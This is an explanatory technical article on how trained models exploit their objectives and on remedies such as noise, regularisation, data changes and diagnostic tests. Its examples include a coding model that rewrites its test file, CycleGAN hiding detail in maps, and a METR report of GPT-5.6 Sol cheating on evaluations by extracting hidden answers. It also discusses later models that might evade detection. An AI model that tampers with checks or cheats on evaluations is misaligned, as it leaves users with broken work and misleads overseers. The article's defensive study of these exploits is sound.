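# Remedies when a model exploits its training objective: noise, regularisation, data changes and new losses

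## What it means to exploit a training objective, and where one can intervene

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a written request, and returns an output, such as a label or a piece of code. The designers choose a training objective, which is a quantity that scores the model's outputs, and a program called an optimiser adjusts the weights step by step to improve the score. The objective is called a loss if training minimises it, as with the average error over a collection of labelled photographs, and a reward if training maximises it.

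The intended task is what the designers want the model to do, and the training objective measures it only in part. For example, an average error over ten thousand photographs covers only those photographs, and a reward for passing tests covers only what the tests check. An exploit is any behaviour that scores well on the training objective without doing the intended task. An optimiser that finds an exploit is working correctly, because it searches for behaviour that scores well, so there is no reason to expect longer or more efficient training to remove the exploit.

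Exploits take different forms in supervised learning and reinforcement learning, the two main styles of training. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, and the loss compares the model's output with that answer. The typical exploit is a shortcut, in which the model relies on a cue, a feature of the input that predicts the answer in the training data but not after conditions change. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the answer. The model produces an output or a series of actions, a scoring procedure turns the result into a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is an exploit in which the model gains reward through a flaw in how the procedure computes it.

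### A bird classifier, an image translator and a programmer

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) uses the example of a model that labels birds in photographs as seabirds or landbirds. The background doesn't determine which kind a bird is, but in ordinary photographs seabirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. A classifier that reads only the background colour will therefore label most such photographs correctly, but will mislabel a gull in a car park. Real systems have failed in the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scans, and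 based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

CycleGAN is an image translator that learns to turn aerial photographs into maps and maps back into photographs. Its loss is low when the maps look real and translating them back reproduces the original photographs. But a real map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map, and an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to recover the original exactly. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the model stores the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for the eye to see.

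A language model that writes code is often rewarded when its code passes a set of tests. If the model can also edit the test file, it can replace the tests with ones that pass whatever the code does. The model then receives the same reward as it would for a correct solution, while the user is left with code that does not work.

The bird classifier gives correct answers throughout training and its fault appears only when seabirds turn up inland, but the programmer's fault is already present during training and visible to anyone who opens the test file. CycleGAN's fault is also present during training. It involves no reinforcement learning, so it falls outside the definition of reward hacking, but it does exploit a loss that measures the wrong thing. This difference in timing affects the repair. Photographs from new places would expose the classifier's fault and could help to retrain it, whereas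 more aerial photographs of the same sort would train CycleGAN further to hide detail.

### Why training finds exploits

Geirhos and colleagues showed the mechanism in a very small case by training a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this problem in at least three ways, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. It learned to use location, and when the researchers put the shapes in other places, it did no better than random guessing.

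The usual check in machine learning would not have caught this. Researchers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other, which catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But a random split leaves the same regularities in both parts, so all three rules pass, and a high test score doesn't show which one the network uses. Only data that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures with the locations shuffled, can be used to tell the rules apart. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the rule people had in mind.

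Several solutions can reach a low loss, so something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. The common answer is that the optimiser finds the one that is easiest to learn. Hong and colleagues include this in their definition of shortcuts as features that are "easy to represent" as well as predictive in training. The star-and-moon network fits this description. It was fully connected, meaning that each pixel position had its own weights, so location was available to it almost directly, while shape had to be assembled from many pixels. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not take this particular shortcut. What counts as easy therefore depends on the design of the model as well as on the data. The explanation also risks being circular, because unless ease is measured separately,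 whatever the network learned can be called easy after the fact. The principle is better used as a guide to where a shortcut is likely to lie than as a law that predicts it.

Collecting more data is a weak remedy on its own. Cows are often photographed on grass, so a hundred times as many photographs of cows, collected in the same way, will contain about a hundred times as much grass, and a model that detects grass will do as well as before. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that opportunities for such shortcuts remain even when the dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Training sets have grown a great deal since then, but the argument concerns how people collect examples, not how many they collect.

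The exploits found by CycleGAN and the programmer can score strictly better than honest work, so an optimiser could favour them even if it had no bias towards easy solutions. A map with hidden detail allows a more exact reconstruction than any map without it, and a model may be able to edit a file when it cannot solve the programming problem.

### The general objective and its points of intervention

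Most of the remedies for exploits change one part of a single formula. Training looks for the model f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(T(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ · R(f)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and y₁ to yₙ are the answers the designers want. T is the transformation the designers apply to each input before it reaches the model; if they apply none, T(x) = x. The loss compares the model's output with the answer, and the sum divided by n is the average loss over the examples. R(f) is a regulariser, a term that favours some solutions over others regardless of the data. For example, the sum of the squared weights favours models with small weights. The number λ, zero or greater, sets how much R matters relative to the loss.

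Noise and filtering act on T. If the exploit depends on a faint or fragile signal, the designers can drown it in noise or filter it out before the model can use it. In CycleGAN, they would do this to the finished map, before the second network turns it back into a photograph. Adding an instruction to a language model's prompts during training also changes T.

Data changes act on T too, or on the pairs of x and y. The designers can collect photographs of seabirds inland, give more weight to those they already have, or paste the birds onto new backgrounds. The loss function stays the same, but a model can no longer get a low average loss by relying on the background.

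With a regulariser, the designers leave the examples unchanged and use R to penalise the exploit itself. How strong R has to be depends on whether the exploit achieves a lower loss than the intended solution. If the two reach exactly the same loss, as with the bird classifier, any λ above zero makes R the deciding factor, and R may favour the exploit. If the exploit scores better, as with the programmer, λ has to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that advantage, and a penalty that large may also keep the model from learning useful things.

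The remaining option is to redesign the loss or the reward so that the exploit no longer scores well. This addresses the cause of the problem when the measure itself is at fault, as it is for CycleGAN. It also requires the most work from the designers, who have to specify more of what they meant. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people resort to learning from examples.

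Reinforcement learning fits the same formula. The model f is a policy, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and the loss is the negative of the reward. The reward may come from a program, such as one that runs tests, or from a reward model, a separate model trained on human or machine preferences to score outputs. The regulariser is often a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, commonly the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The policy also generates much of its own training data, so changing the data requires changing the training tasks or selecting among the policy's outputs.

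Whichever part they change, the designers need knowledge that the original examples lack. They may know which cue the model exploits, have a few cases in which that cue misleads, or have reason to believe that the intended solution is smoother or closer to an earlier model than the exploit is. If that belief is wrong, the remedy can favour the exploit. In the problem that Hong and colleagues study, the features a network extracts from an image are a mixture of genuine causes of the answer and shortcuts, and designers cannot tell which are which before training. A regulariser that shrinks the shortcuts may therefore also shrink the genuine causes.

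### A regression with two features

A problem small enough to solve by hand makes these choices easier to compare. It is a stripped-down relative of the linear problem that Hong and colleagues analyse. The model has to predict a number y from two other numbers, an intended feature u and a cue s. The target always equals the intended feature:

y = u

In the training data the cue is always twice the intended feature, s = 2u. In use, s is independent of u and carries no information about y. The model is a weighted sum of the two features,

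ŷ = a·u + b·s

where ŷ is its prediction, a and b are the weights that training has to find, and the loss is the average of (ŷ − y)².

The intended solution is a = 1, b = 0, and the pure shortcut is a = 0, b = ½. Both fit the training data perfectly, as does every other pair of weights for which a + 2b = 1, and no amount of data with s = 2u can separate them. The factor of two gives the cue an advantage in the sense discussed above, because the cue needs only half the weight to produce the same output.

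### How much an exploit can distort a measurement

In June 2026 exploits left the ability of a leading language model uncertain by a factor of more than twenty. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can manage, based on how long the task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, takes skilled professionals. It then fits a curve that relates human time to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person, so the horizon is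 not the length of time the model works.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks at a higher detected rate than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

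METR considers none of these figures robust. When METR (2026) announced the current version of its task suite in January, the suite contained 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more. METR regards any value above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. The two higher figures are above that limit, and the interval around the lowest extends far beyond it. Excluding the cheating attempts also leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

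The model was not being trained on these test scores. They show that it exploits a measure when it can, as one would expect if flawed training objectives had rewarded such behaviour, but they do not establish that this was the cause. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of exploitation. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not alter its conclusions.

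Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has since built a benchmark called CheatBench to measure how often models do so, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. A spread that wide suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable in current models. We cannot tell from these rates which training choices made the difference, because the models differ in nearly everything else too.

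A low rate of observed misbehaviour could also mean that a model hides it well. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious misbehaviour. METR wrote that it would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

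## Diagnosing the exploit and setting the test a remedy must pass

A high training score doesn't show whether a model uses the intended solution or an exploit, but designers can find out in five steps. They state the intended task, list what the training objective leaves unmeasured, break the suspected cue, measure how the model's behaviour changes, and compare the result with a control run. The control run uses the same data and settings but makes the exploit impossible.

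The task statement must be specific enough to judge an output by. "Label the birds" is too loose, because a classifier that relies on the background also labels birds. A better statement is "Give a bird the same label wherever it stands", which specifies a change that should not affect the output. For CycleGAN, the statement might be that the map contains only what an ordinary map contains. For the programmer, it might be that the code works on inputs outside the tests and the test file is unchanged.

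Comparing this statement with the loss or reward shows what goes unmeasured, such as faint patterns in CycleGAN's maps or changes to the programmer's test file. Each gap makes an exploit possible, but only an experiment can show whether training produced one.

### Breaking the cue

The basic experiment changes the cue and leaves everything else alone. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, did this with ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, recognised cardboard cartons only 48% of the time, compared with 76% across all classes. Many of the carton photographs in the training set had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but those in the validation set did not. When the researchers laid a similar watermark over every validation photograph, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but accuracy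 on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The rise is better evidence than the fall, because any overlay might make objects harder to see, but it would not make cartons easier to recognise unless the model was using the watermark.

Editing can itself cause a large change in output, so the experiment also needs a placebo, an edit of the same kind that should make no difference. For the bird classifier, the placebo for replacing water with land is replacing one stretch of water with another. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested an automatic procedure for finding shortcuts that at first compared suspicious edits with minor changes such as flips and crops, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos as shortcuts. Alavi switched the comparison to placebos after seeing these results, and the procedure then confirmed none.

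Someone also has to inspect a sample of the edits. An edit may damage the intended features, so that the output should change, or it may fail to alter the cue, so that an unchanged output is uninformative. Alavi found that the second problem was common with image-generating software. Only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. Text is harder to inspect, because rewriting an answer to make it more cheerful may also change its grammar or length. *RATE* (2024), a method for testing reward models, therefore has a language model rewrite the answer a second time to reverse the change. If the reward model's scores do not return to their original values, the rewriting has altered something else.

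### Measuring the change

Worst-group accuracy is the usual measure for a classifier when the cue it might exploit is known. Researchers group the test examples by combination of label and cue, compute the accuracy within each group, and report the lowest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for this purpose called Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

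Average accuracy can favour the wrong model. Suppose the cue agrees with the right answer in 95% of the data. A shortcut classifier gets all of those cases right and the rest wrong, so it scores 95% overall. An intended classifier that gets 90% right whether or not the cue agrees scores only 90%.

| | Cue agrees (95% of data) | Cue misleads (5%) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
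| Shortcut classifier | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Intended classifier | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The shortcut classifier beats the intended one by five points on average accuracy but trails it by ninety on worst-group accuracy. If the cue agrees with the label in a proportion p of the data, the shortcut classifier's average accuracy is 100p%, which exceeds the intended classifier's 90% whenever p is above 0.9. Designers who choose between models by average accuracy will then choose the shortcut classifier.

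Worst-group accuracy has limits. The designers must know the cue to form the groups, and the group that matters most is often small. With 56 test images and a measured accuracy of 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 73%. Conditions can also change within a group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in a minority group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the existing remedies.

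The estimated treatment effect measures how much the output changes when only the cue changes, and it can be computed without groups. For a numerical cue, Hong and colleagues draw 100 random values from a standard normal distribution, feed them to the model, and take the standard deviation of the outputs. A model that does not use the cue gives the same output each time, so its effect is zero. In the regression with two features, the prediction was ŷ = a·u + b·s. With u held fixed, only b·s varies, so the standard deviation is close to the absolute value of b. The intended solution has an effect of 0 and the pure shortcut has an effect of about ½, although both have zero training loss.

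For a classifier, the designers should apply this measure to the numerical score behind the label, because the label may not change. Alavi trained classifiers on pictures with eight artificial cues that tended to agree. Changing one cue rarely changed the label, because the other seven still favoured the original label. A test that counted changed labels therefore detected none of the cues in three of five training runs. A test based on the score detected all eight cues.

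In reinforcement learning, designers can compare the training reward with a better judge that they withhold from training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. They shifted each scale so that the language model's average before optimisation was 0, since the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. During optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

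Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the language model is exploiting the proxy. A gap alone doesn't prove that training has done harm. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects for noise as much as for quality, so an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. As the proxy score rises, the gap widens, but the expected gold score rises too. A falling gold score is stronger evidence of harm, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation in this strict sense, as the regime where more proxy reward means less true reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar divergence in newer systems, where reinforcement learning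 reliably raised the observed reward but performance on hidden safety objectives failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

For the programmer, the withheld judge could be a larger set of tests stored where the model cannot edit them. It also has to stay out of the designers' decisions, because if they keep whichever training run it scores highest, they are optimising against its flaws too. The gold model in the experiment was correct by definition, but people and test suites make mistakes, so an exploit that both judges wrongly reward will leave no gap between their scores.

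Hidden signals such as CycleGAN's need different measures, because nobody can separate the hidden pattern from the map and look at it. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, proposed two. Let G be the network that turns a photograph into a map, and F the network that turns the map back into a photograph. Sensitivity to noise is

SN(σ) = (1/N) Σᵢ MSE(F(G(xᵢ) + ε), F(G(xᵢ)))

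where x₁ to x_N are test photographs, ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of two images. Noise too faint to alter the visible map should barely alter the reconstruction, unless F is reading something equally faint. Bashkirova and colleagues add up the result over a range of σ, but the shape of the curve is informative too. Without a hidden signal, they expect the error to grow in proportion to the noise. With one, it shot up and levelled off at σ = 0.08, or about 10 of the 256 levels of brightness.

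Reconstruction honesty compares two errors:

RH = (1/N) Σᵢ [‖F(Q(G(xᵢ))) − xᵢ‖ − ‖F(G(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖]

Here ‖·‖ is the size of the difference between two images, and Q replaces the colour of every pixel in the map with the nearest colour that real maps use. This wipes out faint variations and keeps the visible content. RH is therefore the extra error that appears when F has only the visible map to work from. Despite the name, a high value means a dishonest reconstruction, and the ideal is zero. (The published equation subtracts the paired image Yᵢ where this one has xᵢ, but the paper's text describes an error in reconstructing the original photograph.)

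It makes sense to compute both measures because they can disagree. On frames from a driving game, an image translator called UNIT had about a quarter of CycleGAN's RH but about four-fifths of its sensitivity to noise (SN). A network can be fragile without hiding anything, which would raise only SN. Q would preserve a message written in permitted colours, so RH might not detect it.

### Comparing with a control run

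None of these numbers measures how well the model could do without the exploit. To measure that, the designers need the control run, such as training a coding model with a test file it cannot edit, or training a bird classifier on the same birds with backgrounds assigned at random.

Another of Alavi's experiments shows that a repaired model's accuracy can mislead unless it is compared with the accuracy achievable without the exploit. Alavi trained a model to tell small pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, after adding four artificial cues, including a coloured border and a patch in the corner, that each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave 99.2% average accuracy and 0% worst-group accuracy. After a repair that randomised all four cues, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%. The animals alone supported an accuracy of only about 73%, so the repair had recovered nearly all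 the accuracy it could, even though the result was far below 99.2%.

### Questions that decide the remedy

Li and colleagues sort remedies by how much the designers must know about the cue. Some methods require no knowledge of it, some require its type (such as "background"), and some require a label for it on every image, though others try to infer those labels. Methods that require less knowledge take less work to apply, but designers always need some information beyond the training data, which cannot identify the shortcut on its own. When the cue is unknown, examining the model's mistakes is a good way to look for it, as it was with the cartons.

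*Is the cue fragile?* The designers can add increasingly strong noise and see whether the exploit or the intended behaviour fails first. The faint pattern that CycleGAN hides in its maps fails long before the visible map does, so noise is a candidate remedy. It is not one for a classifier that identifies birds by a watery background, because the background survives any noise that leaves the bird recognisable. Nor is it one for a model that replaces a test file, because that exploit does not depend on a faint signal.

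*Can the designers remove the cue without harming the intended features?* They can crop a metal token out of an X-ray, but the rest of the scan may still reveal the hospital. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which concerns software that grades learners' speech, points out that many remedies work only if the cue is an explicit input to the model, which designers can delete or penalise. Even removing the cue completely can reduce accuracy when the intended features aren't enough to classify every example. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the model had labelled some unclear pictures correctly only because of the cues, and it got them wrong once the cues were gone.

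*Is the cue correlated with the intended features?* Correlation measures how often they occur together, and an edit may still be able to separate them. A watermark on every photograph of a carton would be perfectly correlated with cartons but easy to paint over. Correlation matters most for regularisers, which have to separate the features using the training data as they stand. Hong and colleagues found that the benefit of regularisation declined rapidly when they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.5 between a shortcut and the intended features that the designers had not identified.

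*Is the fault in the data or in the scoring?* Designers can imagine training data that cover every condition of use and ask whether the exploit would still score as well as the intended solution. If the cue agreed with the answer in only half of the data, the shortcut classifier in the table would average 50% and the intended classifier 90%, so the fault is in the data. Adding more programming problems would not reduce the reward for replacing the tests, so the fault in that case is in the scoring. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes two common scoring faults in language models: checking only the final answer when the reasoning matters too, and using a reward model that favours surface features such as length. Such a reward model has itself learned a shortcut, so a fault in the policy's scoring may be a fault in the reward model's data.

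### Writing the acceptance test

The designers should decide what counts as a successful repair before they attempt one. With several measures and many settings to try, some combination will look good by chance, and it's easy to settle on that one afterwards. Alavi recorded in advance how many damaging edits a repair of the bird classifier should tolerate: 10% if it covered only the background, and 50% if it also covered the watermark. Because the prediction was on record, the error was plain when the true limits turned out to be about 3% and 21%. The original calculation had ignored the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird.

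For the bird classifier, a test might require the following, with thresholds that the designers adjust to the stakes:

- The treatment effect of the background is no larger than that of a placebo edit.
- Average accuracy, with every group weighted equally, is at most two points below the control run.
- Both conditions hold in each of ten training runs with different random seeds.
- No group, including groups formed from other suspected cues, is more than three points below the control run.

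The test sets a threshold on the exploit so that a partial improvement doesn't count as a fix. A remedy that halves the model's reliance on the background may be worth having, but the model will still fail on some birds inland.

The limit on lost performance guards against remedies that remove the exploit along with everything useful the model learned. In the regression, setting both weights to zero gives a perfect treatment effect of 0 but makes the model useless. The loss must be measured against the control run, because the unrepaired model's score includes what it gained from the exploit. In the 95-to-5 example, the intended classifier's ordinary average accuracy is five points below the shortcut classifier's, so a rule that allowed a loss of only two points from the shortcut classifier's score would reject it.

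A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. Repeating a run with different seeds helps show whether its result was luck. In one of Alavi's tests, three runs of the same method gave worst-group accuracies from 64.8% to 76.8%. Results can vary even more in reinforcement learning, where the same remedy has stopped a model from overwriting its tests in some runs and failed in others. If a remedy fails in a third of runs, three runs will all succeed about 30% of the time, and ten runs less than 2% of the time. An average over seeds can hide such failures, so the designers should also look at the worst run.

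Searching for a second exploit is necessary because fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that the usual evaluation, which measures accuracy on data without the known cue, mainly confirms that the model avoids that cue. It doesn't show that the model uses the intended features.

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the score for the right label. Suppose the intended features always add 3, while the background and a watermark each add 4 when they agree with the label and subtract 4 when they don't. If only the watermark disagrees, the total is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3, and the model is right. Once a repair removes the background's influence, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model is wrong about every such photograph. Where both cues disagree with the label,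 the repair raises the total from −5 to −1, but the model is still wrong. Worst-group accuracy is therefore zero before and after the repair, even though a whole group has gone from right to wrong.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with photographs of birds. A repair for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each cue separately. In their UrbanCars dataset, each image of a car has two cues, the background and a nearby object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images, and worst-group accuracy mostly reflects that small group. They also report a background gap, which is how far accuracy drops when only the background is unusual, and an object gap, which is how far it drops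 when only the object is. Alavi found that one method of reweighting the training examples closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

In reinforcement learning, designers can seldom list the possible exploits in advance. A coding model that can no longer edit the test file might instead write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Checking that the file is unchanged would miss this exploit, but withheld tests with new inputs would catch it, because the code still does not solve the problem.

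## Adding noise or filtering out the hidden signal

CycleGAN's exploit depends on a pattern too faint to see, so designers can disturb the pattern without visibly changing the map. Researchers have tried random noise, coarse rounding, a frequency filter and a denoising network. They have also changed the loss by adding another discriminator or giving reconstruction less weight.

### How CycleGAN trains

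*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduces CycleGAN, an image translator trained without matched pairs. The model was trained on a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, but was not given the matches between them. CycleGAN consists of four networks. The generator G turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and the generator F turns a map y into a photograph F(y). The discriminator D_Y estimates whether a map is real or came from G, and D_X estimates whether a photograph is real or came from F.

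A training step works as follows:

1. G translates a photograph into a map, and F translates that map back into a photograph.
2. F translates a real map into a photograph, and G translates that photograph back into a map.
3. The optimiser adjusts G and F so that the discriminators rate the translations as real and both round trips end close to where they began.
4. The optimiser adjusts D_Y and D_X to get better at telling translations from real images.

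The two generators minimise the sum

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λ · L_cyc

The L_GAN terms are low when the discriminators mistake translations for real images. The last term is the cycle-consistency loss,

L_cyc = average of ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + average of ‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the pixels of two images. Zhu and colleagues set its weight λ to 10.

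The cycle loss is necessary because the discriminators check only whether an image looks real. G could turn a photograph of a harbour into a convincing map of a forest, and D_Y would still classify it as real. Zhu and colleagues expected the cycle loss to prevent this, assuming that G and F should be exact inverses. That requires a one-to-one correspondence between photographs and maps.

### Why the generators hide information

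Aerial photographs and maps break this assumption, because many different photographs have the same correct map. If G produced the same map for two different photographs, F would return the same reconstruction for both, so at least one reconstruction would be wrong. G can lower the cycle loss by making the two maps differ slightly, in a way that F can detect but D_Y can't.

Chu and colleagues noticed that a white roof with a pattern of black dots was solid grey in the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. To find out how the map carried them, the researchers added noise to it. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 of the 256 brightness levels damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any larger amount. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG file also destroyed the reconstruction. But when they smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, the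 damage quickly fell to its minimum. The information was therefore mostly in faint variations from one pixel to the next (a high-frequency, low-amplitude signal).

Both generators contribute to the exploit. Chu and colleagues found that adding a suitable faint pattern to almost any map made F produce any photograph they chose. The required pattern became fainter as training went on, so F was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals while G was producing them.

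The hidden signal matters even to someone who needs only the maps, because once F can rely on it, the cycle loss no longer tests whether the visible map is right. Bashkirova and colleagues show a car that CycleGAN labelled partly as building and partly as tree, and then reconstructed perfectly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an account of the case, likewise concludes that the generator satisfies the cycle loss without learning the intended translation.

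A many-to-one translation encourages hiding but isn't necessary for it. Bashkirova and colleagues found the same sensitivity to noise when they translated between two computer-generated actors performing the same actions, where each image has one correct counterpart. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) found it when they translated masks, simple outlines of cell nuclei, into microscope images. In one case the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet the other generator recovered the whole mask almost perfectly. They suggest that the discriminator didn't penalise this because an image with some nuclei missing looks just as real.

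### Noise, a guess discriminator and a lower cycle weight

The simplest remedy that Bashkirova and colleagues tested adds fresh random noise ε to the map before F receives it. The part of the cycle loss that concerns photographs becomes

‖F(G(x) + ε) − x‖₁

If the noise is about as strong as the hidden signal, F can't recover the signal reliably, so G gains less by producing it. The noise has to be present during training, because adding it to a finished model's maps would spoil the reconstructions without making the maps more accurate.

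For the maps, they used noise with a standard deviation of 0.06, with pixel values running from −1 to 1. That is about 8 brightness levels, well above the 3 that ruined the reconstructions in Chu and colleagues' experiments. They chose the smallest value at which the reconstruction lost details it should lose, such as road texture. Designers can apply the same rule to other tasks if they can name something the translation should discard.

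Their other remedy is a guess discriminator. It receives the original photograph and the reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction, while the generators learn to fool it. An ordinary discriminator never receives a real and a generated image with the same content, so the guess discriminator has an easier task. The reason the guess loss should discourage hiding is less clear, because a perfect reconstruction would fool the guess discriminator completely, and a hidden signal helps to produce one.

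Bashkirova and colleagues tested both remedies on GTA, a set of frames from a driving game with label maps that colour each pixel by type of object, and on aerial photographs with Google maps. The table gives their results, including those for a combination of the two remedies that appears in the published version of their paper. Overlap measures the accuracy of the generated maps. For each class of object, it is the area where both the generated and correct maps show that class, divided by the area where at least one does. Higher is better. Honesty (RH) and sensitivity (SN) are the measures of hidden signals defined earlier. Lower is better for both, and the ideal honesty score is zero.

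| Training method | GTA overlap | GTA honesty | GTA sensitivity | Google Maps overlap | Google Maps honesty | Google Maps sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 | 0.175 | 21.8 | 251 |
| Noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 | 0.187 | 12.3 | 222 |
| Guess loss | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 | 0.184 | 7.5 | 235 |
| Noise and guess loss | 0.17 | 6.1 | 151 | 0.19 | −0.5 | 238 |

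The remedies improved honesty much more than they improved the maps. On GTA, noise cut the honesty score, where lower is better, by two-thirds but raised overlap by only 0.010. Pix2pix, a supervised model that learned from matched pairs, reached an overlap of 0.337, so noise closed about 6% of the gap between CycleGAN and pix2pix. The pairs give pix2pix information that CycleGAN lacks, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the small gain suggests that hiding was only a minor cause of CycleGAN's errors, or that the generators didn't learn much better maps once hiding became harder. A model can also have a good honesty score and translate badly. MUNIT, an image translator trained with a cycle loss, had the best honesty score on GTA, at 2.5, but an overlap of only 0.084.

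The apparently strongest result, the fall in sensitivity on GTA from 447 to 94, is partly to be expected, because SN measures how well F withstands random noise and the remedy trains F to do that. One of the conference reviewers of the work by Bashkirova and colleagues pointed this out. Honesty is a fairer test because it rounds the map's colours, which the noise remedy doesn't train for. The guess loss beat noise on this test on Google Maps, 7.5 to 12.3. Noise did better on GTA, but the scores, 9.2 ± 7.4 and 11.4 ± 7.0, vary too much for the difference to mean much.

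The weight on the cycle loss is another complication, because lowering it is itself a possible remedy that reduces the reward for exact reconstruction. The paper's main text recommends a smaller weight for the richer kind of image, such as the photographs, and reports a "substantial improvement" in the quality of the generated images. According to the appendix, however, lowering the two weights of an otherwise unmodified CycleGAN on GTA from 10 and 10 to values such as 5 and 3 produced "unreliable translation". Both statements could be true if a lower weight helps only alongside another remedy, but the paper gives no figures for the lower weight alone.

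The same appendix shows that the GTA run with noise used weights of 5 and 3, and that runs with the guess loss used much lower weights on every dataset. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the effect came from the guess loss and how much from the change in weights. Noise was tested fairly on Google Maps, where the weights stayed at 10, and on the two actors. On Google Maps, honesty improved from 21.8 to 12.3, but sensitivity fell by only 12%. On the two actors, sensitivity fell from 6.5 to 1.1.

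In theory, a lower weight may not be enough. As long as the discriminators don't detect the hidden signal, it barely raises the generators' adversarial loss, so any weight above zero still favours it. A very low weight would weaken that incentive, but also the only term that ties a map to its own photograph.

Chu and colleagues proposed a different change but left it for later work. They would add a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where G could store the missing detail openly. Training would then put less pressure on G to hide detail in the visible map. But without a limit on what the extra channel can hold, G could store the whole photograph there, and the cycle loss would again fail to test the visible map.

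### Rounding instead of random noise

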